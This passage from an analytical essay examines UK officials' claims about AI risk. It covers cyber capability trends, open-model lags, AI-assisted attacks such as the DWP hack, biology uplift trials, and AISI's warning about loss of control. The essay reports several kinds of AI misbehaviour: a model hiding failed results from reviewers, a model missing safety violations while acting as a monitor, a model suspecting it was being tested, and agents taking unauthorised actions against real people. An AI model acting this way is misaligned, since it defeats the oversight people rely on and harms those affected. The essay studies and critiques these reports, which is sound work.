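| 8 months | 5.7-fold | 68 hours | 17 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the largest figure is nearly ten weeks and the smallest is about two days. Kendall's forecast of "weeks" is well supported if AI needs to succeed only half the time, but at an 80% success rate it depends on progress staying fast. Her forecast may even be cautious for some kinds of programming. AISI cites a test in which a recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress on a software rebuild that would have taken a human engineer weeks. None of this gives a date for successful attacks on well-defended companies.

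In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) made a different kind of timescale claim. He gave no doubling time but said that AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems "faster than any human team can patch them". This compares the speed of attackers' tools with the speed of repair, but he cited no measurement of either. His example was that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, which is strong evidence of its ability to find flaws but doesn't show how long the repairs took.

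By June the wording had improved. Liz Kendall said in her speech to London Tech Week that "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months. The word "some" makes the claim defensible, but listeners still could not tell which capabilities she meant.

The loose wording did little harm in the April letter, because the advice was to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified in basic security and sign up for free warnings. Those steps are sensible whether the doubling time is four months or eight. A minister would need much more exact wording to justify an expensive deadline.

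### How long a capability takes to reach attackers

A criminal gang can't use a model that only its developer can access. Researchers usually estimate how long a capability takes to spread (the diffusion lag) from open-weight models, since anyone can download them. They take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

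In July 2026 AISI measured the lag for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using 70 of its short cyber tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the model it matched. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

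CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies the same four-month gap. For Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI reported the gap in ability rather than in time, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. The institutes were less certain about Kimi K3 than about other models because its score depended on a single benchmark.

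Others measure general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from METR's task lengths, but it promotes open models and would like the gap to look small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

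| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber tasks, open models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and ranges, open models of 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
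| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |

The most important disagreement is between lags measured on public benchmarks and those measured on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the answers by accident, so a lag measured on public tests may be too short. AISI uses its own tasks, which is a reason to prefer its range for cyber. The choice of tests also affects comparisons between years. If researchers use the same benchmarks throughout, open models eventually get full marks and the gap seems to vanish. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead uses the benchmarks that defined the frontier when each model came out.

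A lag of four months means that an open model has just matched a closed model that is four months old. It does not mean that open models will match today's best model in four months. In July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind by this measure, but it reached at most 24% of the milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated it on that one test in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, if CAISI scored the two models in the same way.

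A lag can also be turned into a difference in task length. If closed models double every 5.5 months and open ones trail by 4.4, the closed models' tasks are

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long, which is the ratio Mozilla gives. Mozilla also estimates that open models double every 3.9 months. Taken literally, the open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. A small difference between two short trends is a poor basis for such a prediction.

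These estimates cover only the lag between public releases. A state with its own leading AI company may have no lag, and a criminal who gets past a closed model's safeguards does not have to wait for an open one. But most gangs will need extra time after an open release to rent hardware, remove the model's refusals and build the software around it. The estimates don't include that time, so the delay for an ordinary gang could be much longer than four months.

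### How long defenders need

Repair times vary even more. Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme that ministers recommended in April, requires organisations to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that 8% were still open after a year.

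Old systems that no longer receive fixes have to be replaced, which takes longer still. In February 2026 CISA gave American federal agencies 12 to 18 months to remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar equipment. Changing the encryption that quantum computers threaten takes even longer, with official deadlines well into the 2030s.

Suppose a leading model gains a dangerous ability today, attackers get it after a lag L, and a company needs a time R to replace the system that the ability threatens. If the company starts after a delay s, it is exposed for

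s + R − L

If the lag is 6 months and the company immediately starts a replacement that takes 18 months, it is exposed for 12 months. If the board first spends 6 months discussing the matter, the exposure is 18 months. Shortening the lag to 4 months adds 2 months of exposure in either case.

To avoid any exposure, the company would have to start 12 months before the leading model gained the ability. For slow replacements, waiting until a test shows the ability is therefore too late, and the decision has to depend on a forecast. Uncertainty about doubling times then makes a large difference to the start date. If the dangerous ability is the eight-hour horizon in the worked example, the company should start 11 months after Sonnet 4.5's release on the faster trend and 27 months after it on the slower one.

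The company may be able to disconnect the old system from the internet within a month. In that case, R for that danger is one month, and the six-month lag is more than enough. Even if the company is still exposed when attacks become possible, it suffers damage only if an attacker chooses it and succeeds.

The lag gives defenders a single head start, during which they can use the best models to find and fix old flaws before attackers have similar models. It helps much less with flaws discovered later, when attackers already have a capable model, because defenders then have to install each fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

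Attackers can even start that race early. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Even users who install every update the day it arrives are exposed for a while, and only the browser's developers can close that gap, by releasing updates sooner or publishing the code later.

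### What a timescale claim must specify

A complete claim specifies an event, an actor, a threshold, a probability, a start date and an end date. Leaving out the actor hides the diffusion lag, because a state may have a capability months before a gang does. Leaving out the threshold lets a forecaster decide afterwards how much was enough to count. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Element | Vague | Checkable |
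|---|---|---|
| Event | Cyberattacks will be transformed | AI breaks into a company's network and encrypts its files, with no human choosing the steps |
| Actor | Adversaries | Criminals using an open-weight model |
| Threshold | At scale | At least ten British companies with more than 250 staff |
| Probability | Anticipated | 30% |
| Start date | Soon | 1 January 2027 |
| End date | Months, not years | 31 December 2027 |

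Together, the entries in the last column make one forecast: "There is a 30% chance that during 2027 criminals using an open-weight model will break into at least ten British companies with more than 250 staff and encrypt their files, with no human choosing the steps." A board could weigh that 30% against the cost of replacing its old servers, and in early 2028 investigators could begin to work out whether the forecast had come true.

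## What real attacks show

A test can show that a model can break into a network. A real attack also shows that someone wanted to do it, could get a suitable model and found a victim vulnerable to the method. Tests provide very little evidence on whether AI attacks work against defended systems, and almost none on whether attackers choose to use them. One successful attack can settle both questions for one attacker and one victim, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are or whether the attacker would have failed without AI.

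### Who sees an attack

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports | The damage, and the traces left on the network | The attacker's side, and attacks that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Government agencies' case files | Patterns across many victims, sometimes with secret intelligence | Attacks too small to reach the agency |
| AI companies' misuse reports | What the attacker asked the model to do, and what it did | Other companies' models, open-weight models and often the harm to victims |
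| Security firms' research | Customers' networks, malware and sometimes the attackers' own servers | Organisations that aren't customers, and usually the attacker's exchanges with the model |

Victims struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI, because a phishing email or malware can look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The AI company's logs are the best evidence, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a rented computer leaves no such logs. The NCSC can fill some of these gaps with classified intelligence, but readers of its assessments can't tell where it has done so.

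Surveys are much weaker evidence. Darktrace (2026), which sells protection against AI-driven threats, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals, and 87% said they were seeing more of these threats. Most respondents had no reliable way of knowing whether an attacker had used AI, so the result mainly measures their impressions.

### The documented cases

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is still one of the most detailed public cases. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords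 that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but outside researchers disputed how much this meant. The share depends on what one counts. If a model runs 900 of an operation's 1,000 commands and a person makes the five decisions that matter, the operation could fairly be called either "90% AI" or "run by humans". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that defenders normally share to help others look for the same intruder. He also said the methods were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Without those traces or the victims' names, outsiders could not verify most of Anthropic's account. Test results from 2026 make the account easier to believe, since models have now completed long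 attacks without human help.

In February 2026, Amazon's security staff described a different kind of attacker. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a network and the internet, in over 55 countries. People directed the campaign and used AI to plan attacks and write tools. Amazon had found some of the attackers' own files, including plans written by a model, which are better evidence than traces on a victim's network. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check. When the attackers met better defences, they tended to move on to easier targets. This is rare evidence of how such attacks fare against defended systems, though more skilled attackers might have persisted.

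Darktrace reported a narrower use of AI. It found malware written by a language model in attacks that exploited React2Shell, a flaw made public in December 2025 that affects widely used web software. The company wrote that the significance of the finding "isn't novelty" and that AI makes usable attack tools easier to produce. A malware sample can show who or what wrote the code, but it rarely shows whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model.

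By autumn 2026 government agencies were reporting a broader pattern. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November by three NCSC staff, described software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Developers had built it for authorised security testing, but criminals were using it too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

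The NCSC's staff described the attacks but gave no counts. The software works faster than a person, tries everything, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. It exploited no new weaknesses, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The software is also noisy, so defenders who are watching can easily detect it. This supports the suspicion that models that do well on an undefended cyber range would set off alarms on a monitored network. The NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

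Two other governments have reported attacks of this kind. The European Commission confirmed an AI-assisted attack on its systems in October. Martin wrote that the attackers had reportedly used one of the programs the NCSC described, and that the FBI had warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using the same program. On 30 November the Canadian government disclosed unauthorised activity on its networks, which "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI tools. According to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, a summary of official notices and press reports, Canada's foreign ministry took its import and export permit system offline and restored it on 28 November. Neither the Commission nor Canada has said which AI tools were involved, and Canada has published no technical evidence, so public information doesn't show how much of either attack the AI carried out.

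### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. Its staff detected suspicious activity on the evening of 25 November 2026 and took down many online services the next day, though regular payments continued. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, that the attackers had used AI.

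According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Prime Minister Burnham first told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI. He was more certain a little later, "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street was more careful, writing that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department "believed" the attack was AI-enabled. KBY Technologies found that the department's public notice, last updated the day before, did not mention AI.

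No one used a term from the probability yardstick or named the agency that made the judgement. The government also hasn't said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, objected that the hack "was done by humans". She and Burnham could both be right, since "AI-enabled" covers everything from a hacker who asks a chatbot for help to a model that works alone for hours.

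The published reason, the speed and nature of the activity, could be weak or strong evidence. Attackers have used fast automated programs for decades, so speed alone doesn't distinguish AI from an ordinary script. Suppose that before looking at the details, an investigator gives a 15% chance that AI was involved, and that great speed appears in 90% of AI-assisted attacks and 60% of others. Seeing it multiplies the odds by

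0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

which raises the chance only from 15% to about 21%. But the "nature" of the activity might have been much more distinctive, such as an intruder that tried every possible route and changed its approach within seconds of each failure. If that appears in 60% of AI-assisted attacks and 5% of others, the odds go up by a factor of 12 and the chance rises to about 68%. These figures are invented, but they show why "speed and nature" can't tell the public how good the evidence is.

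McFadden declined to promise full disclosure because details could help future attackers. That is a good reason not to explain how the intruders got in, but a much weaker one for not saying which agency judged that they had used AI, or how likely it thought this was. The government has not yet shown that AI was involved, though it is plausible, particularly as the NCSC had warned of similar attacks that same week. Burnham has ordered an investigation, which may produce better evidence.

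### More attacks in November than in the previous six months

Burnham also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the claim without a source for the figures. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, wrote that the NCSC had "logged" the attacks, but Faisal wrote that they had been "reported to" the NCSC. The difference matters because the NCSC's investigators, if they decide which attacks are AI-assisted, may at least use the same criteria for every case, whereas victims may each mean something different by the term.

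Burnham gave no definition or numbers. The comparison would be true whether the count rose from 6 attacks in six months to 7 in November or from 600 to 700.

The NCSC's earlier statements in November are also inconclusive. According to Martin, its officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation as of 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common without attacks increasing overall.

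A count of AI-assisted attacks can also rise because investigators get better at recognising AI. Suppose there are always 100 attacks a month. From May to October, investigators label 2 a month as AI-assisted, for a total of 12. In November they know better what to look for and label 15. The prime minister could then truthfully say that investigators identified more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, even though attackers had changed nothing.

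With a steady number of attacks, the share labelled AI-assisted has to rise more than sixfold for the claim to be true. This could easily happen in a month when the NCSC had just published a description of the signs, and when ministers and journalists were asking about AI after every incident. The same counts could also arise in two other ways:

| What really happened | Labelled, May to October | Labelled, November |
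|---|---|---|
| Investigators got better at recognising AI | 12 of 600 attacks | 15 of 100 |
| Attackers switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway | 12 of 600 | 15 of 100 |
| AI brought extra attacks | 12 of 600 | 15 of 113 |

The first two explanations would produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the NCSC could apply November's criteria to its case files from May to October and count again. If it now found about 90 AI-assisted attacks among the 600, the rise came from a change in labelling, but if it still found about 12, attackers really were using AI more. Ideally the reviewers would not know the month of each case. The test would work only if the old files contain enough detail, and investigators who weren't thinking about AI may not have kept the relevant logs.

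The third explanation is the most worrying, because it means victims suffer attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If it is correct, the monthly total would rise, but only from 100 to 113. If attacks occur independently, a monthly total of about 100 varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, and it varies more in practice because real attacks come in clusters. One month of data therefore could not confirm the rise, although several consecutive months at 113 would be much more convincing. The NCSC would also need to publish how serious the attacks were, because fifteen blocked login attempts matter less than one disabled benefits system.

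The NCSC's published counts of all incidents don't help much, because they are mostly annual and the categories may have changed. In spring 2026 Horne said the centre was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate the NCSC would reach 80 such incidents in about 20 weeks, but Constantin reported 80 for the whole year to August 2026. Either the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents or someone misreported a number.

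The more serious categories are clearer, but they contain few incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that "highly significant" incidents, which seriously affect central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy, rose from 12 to 18 in the year to August 2025. No incident reached the top category, a national emergency. Press coverage can also change the attribution. Horne linked about 75% of some 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure to states, according to RUSI, but Computer Weekly's headline blamed hostile states for all 200.

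AI-assisted attacks probably did rise this autumn. The NCSC described specific programs and how they behave, the FBI issued its own warning, and the rise began soon after much more capable open-weight models came out. The size of the rise is unknown, and Burnham's comparison adds little until the NCSC publishes the numbers behind it.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

If AI is helping attackers, one place to look for the effect is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known exploitation. This interval has shrunk dramatically, but most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported these averages in 2024:

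| Period | Average time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

In early 2024 the best models could complete only about a tenth of apprentice-level cyber tasks, so they can hardly explain a fall that had already happened by 2023. Attackers could speed up without AI. For instance, researchers often publish working examples of how to exploit a flaw, and criminals can use ordinary software to scan the whole internet for vulnerable systems.

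More recent figures show a smaller change. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had exploited about 24% of them on or before the day of disclosure in 2024 and about 29% in 2025. These percentages include attacks that began before disclosure, by people who must have found the flaw independently rather than reacting to the news. AI could also help attackers find flaws, but VulnCheck's figures don't show whether it did.

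Darktrace reported that attackers exploited a vulnerable cloud system less than 120 seconds after its owner put it online. This figure measures time from when the system went online, not from when the flaw became public, and a simple program that constantly scans the internet could have found the system just as quickly.

Average times from disclosure to exploitation can look too short for 2026, because attackers may not yet have exploited some of the newest flaws. Suppose software makers disclose two flaws on 1 November 2026, and attackers exploit one after 5 days and the other after 100. A researcher who calculates the average in early December can count only the first and reports 5 days, but by March the average is 52.5 days. A fair comparison would follow every flaw for the same period, say 30 days, and count how many flaws attackers had exploited by then. Comparing flaws disclosed before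 and after the model releases of April and August 2026 would be a reasonable test of AI's effect, though those months also brought many more disclosures.

AI may well be shortening the interval now. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, quickly turned Firefox fixes into exploits, but that was in a study, not a real attack. Many real attackers don't need the speed. Three known flaws accounted for 29 of the NCSC's incidents in the year to August 2025, CPO Magazine reported, and even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that had long had a fix. For an organisation that takes two months to install a fix, it makes little difference whether attackers need five days or five hours to develop an exploit.

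## Warnings about biological weapons and loss of human control

Officials who warn of AI-assisted cyberattacks can examine real intrusions, but there is no public case of a biological attack that depended on an AI model's help, or of an AI system that permanently escaped its developers' control. Assessors of these two dangers therefore rely on proxies, which are things they can measure that should rise and fall with the danger.

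The lack of incidents is less reassuring than it sounds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) first saw models write workable instructions for laboratory experiments in late 2024, about two years ago. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack since then had been p, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)²

If the annual probability of an attack is p, the chance of two years without one is 64% when p is 20%, and still 5% when p is 78%. Two years without an attack therefore rule out only a very high annual risk. The longer history of bioterrorism suggests that few people attempt it and fewer succeed, despite official forecasts of attacks, such as one by a US commission in 2008. But that history mostly concerns people who had no AI to help them.

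### How an uplift study works

The best proxy for biological risk is an uplift study, a trial much like those used to test medicines. Testers recruit novices and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the people marking the results don't know who had the AI. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

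Without a control group, a novice's success is weak evidence that the AI helped, because the same person might have managed with a search engine. Testers also need to keep AI out of the control group's search results, which has become harder as search engines have added AI answers. For safety, testers normally use a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous work.

In AISI's study, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of the two groups' success rates is smaller than 4.7 and depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If that group's success rate had been 10%, the AI group's would have been 34%, or 3.4 times as high, while a rate of 50% would have meant 82% for the AI group, or 1.6 times as high.

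AISI's other biology tests compare models with experts instead of measuring how much they help people. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored about 38%, and the best models of 2025 did up to 60% better. Models also beat experts at diagnosing why an experiment had failed, and from mid-2025 they could do so from photographs. These scores show that a novice can get the knowledge by asking a model, but not that the novice can use it.

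### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

Many biologists object that tacit knowledge is harder to obtain than written instructions. Laboratory work depends on this knowledge, which people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to notice that a sample looks slightly wrong. In a 2023 paper on generative AI, British officials warned that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about biological weapons. They noted that other barriers remained, including equipment and tacit knowledge, but that these had been falling.

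Trials that end with a written answer tend to find large effects of AI access. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people with only the internet averaged 25% on a written plan, and people with the model averaged 63%. Each group had fewer than a dozen members. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems that can be solved at a computer.

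Laboratory results have been much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI on practical tasks that together resembled part of a virology project. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

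| Study | Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Feasible written instructions | 4.7 times the odds with AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Fewer than 12 per group | Score for a written plan | 63% with AI, 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 4 times as high with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing practical laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

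The laboratory trial supports the objection less strongly than the percentages suggest, because they represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are several generations behind today's.

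AISI answers the objection with its own laboratory studies, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard practical tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that the model helped, but the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. AISI gave no success rate for a comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to AI.

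An invented example shows why this dispute matters so much. Suppose an attack requires four separate steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of managing each one. The chance of completing all four is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or about 1 in 600. If AI multiplies the odds by 4.7 for only one step, such as planning, the chance for that step rises to 54% and the overall chance rises to 0.43%, nearly three times as high. If AI helps equally with all four steps, the overall chance is about 8.5%, more than 50 times as high. An even better model for planning would add little as long as practical work stayed hard, but a model that could coach a novice through the practical work would change the threat.

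### "We found uplift" and "we cannot rule it out"

AISI found uplift for written instructions, because even the low end of its interval, 2.8, is well above 1. Hong and colleagues did not find uplift in the laboratory, because their range includes 1, but they could not rule it out, because the range also includes 2.

Developers and governments often act on the weaker of these findings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help a novice, although it had not established that the model would. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe several developers doing the same that year. They also note that one model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but they consider it very uncertain how much such abilities raise the real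 risk, given the practical obstacles. Their report came out too early for them to consider the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Whether a developer says "we cannot rule it out" depends partly on its test. A study with ten participants can't rule out much, so a developer that runs only small studies could say this about almost any model. The statement can still be a good reason to act when the harm would be enormous and the protection is cheap. But its weight depends on how large an effect the test could have detected, and a minister who restates it as "AI can help terrorists build biological weapons" has changed its meaning.

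These studies suggest that some of the relevant knowledge has already spread, though none gives a date for an attack. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in cyber, people can now download models about as knowledgeable as those that outperformed AISI's experts in 2025. Safeguards can delay misuse of closed models, but anyone running an open-weight model can remove them.

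### Proxies for loss of control

For loss of control, assessors need to know both what a model could do and what it tends to do without being asked. AISI's self-replication tests measure what a model could do, by checking whether it can obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto another machine and keep running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks are simplified. Models were also much better at obtaining resources than at copying themselves and continuing to run on the new machine.

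As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate itself or had deliberately hidden its abilities in a test without being told to. Smaller failures do happen. In AISI's cyber test of July 2026, for example, agents took unauthorised action against real people. This was much less serious than a lasting escape, but it is direct evidence of how models behave, whereas the replication scores are evidence only of what models can do.

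### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The most important official warning on this subject is AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, sent the four-page letter on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and this is speeding up development.
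2. As a result, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, has come much closer in recent months.
3. Current safety techniques have significant limitations.
4. There is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
5. As AI systems take over more of the development, people may become less able to monitor them.
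6. On the current course, therefore, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

**AI is speeding up AI development.** This premise has the most figures supporting it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute cited figures from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own work. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

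OpenAI's figure measures how much AI the researchers used, not what they achieved with it. Anthropic's is closer to the point but depends on what counts as "leading". Even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, and people did the other 74% at the old speed, the whole job would go only

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Any larger acceleration would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, or from causes other than AI.

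**Recursive self-improvement is closer.** De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. There is no agreed measure of how far away it is, so this is a judgement based on the trend. Such a trend can easily produce a short timescale. An S-shaped curve through Anthropic's two figures, 1% in February and 26% in August, would reach about 92% by February 2027. But two points can't establish the curve's shape, and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

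**Safety techniques have limitations.** AISI's own tests provide good evidence of this. Faisal reported that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it also saw the written reasoning. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. If misses were independent, a model that broke the rules three times would escape notice all three times in 0.7% of cases at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one. Misses are probably not independent, because a monitor that overlooks one kind of violation is likely to overlook it again.

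**Current techniques may be inadequate for stronger systems.** The institute bases this warning on a lack of evidence that the techniques will work on those systems. That evidence is almost certainly lacking, as it would have been in 2023, because no one can test today's techniques on models that don't exist yet. But a lack of proof that the methods will work doesn't show that they will fail. How much weight it deserves depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which regulators put on the manufacturer in the case of a new aircraft.

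**Monitoring may get weaker.** Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs. Good behaviour in those runs is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published in October 2026, states that progress had already "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. This conclusion compares the speed of capability progress with that of oversight, but AISI has published doubling times for capabilities and no similar measure for oversight.

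De Zoete and Burnikell openly acknowledged their uncertainty, writing "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" before stating that capabilities "could" outrun oversight. In intelligence analysis, "highly uncertain" suggests low analytic confidence, and "could" gives no likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether they thought the chance was 10% or 60%. They also gave no date, and the phrase "on the current course" makes their judgement conditional on companies and governments changing nothing.

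Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a severe form of the evidence dilemma. The concern is reasonable, since the companies would see an acceleration in their internal data long before anyone else. But the warning is hard to refute, because a year with no visible sign of acceleration would fit it just as well as a year with obvious signs. The institute could reduce this problem by naming results that would make it more or less worried, such as a particular score on a test of independent research.

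### Burnham's "tipping point"

Burnham read the institute's conclusion to MPs on 30 November, including the words "highly uncertain". The accompanying press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), left those words out. It gave his basis as his conversations over recent days with the institute and the heads of AI companies.

The claim became firmer within the press release. Its summary of his remarks said that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few or no people. In the quotation beneath it, he said "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He went further when speaking to a committee of MPs, telling them "We're at the tipping point" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The meaning of "tipping point" also changed. In the press release, it was the moment when AI can improve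 itself without human direction, but he described it to the committee as the point where AI could become a technology that "creates significant harm".

A tipping point normally means that change begins to feed on itself. In this case, that depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first generation of AI-built models takes 12 months, and each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. The total time for n generations is

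12 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

If r is 0.5, any number of generations would fit into 24 months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but progress would be explosive until then. If r is 0.9, the first ten generations would take about 78 months. If r is exactly 1, each generation takes a year and there is no tipping point, even if people contribute very little. Full automation could therefore arrive without runaway progress. Neither the prime minister nor the published evidence gives a value for r.

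### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The study found that the company's recent pace was roughly double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

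METR offered two explanations for why the estimate falls when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, Lorica reported. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would then have contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. On that reading AI makes Anthropic's progress about

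2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

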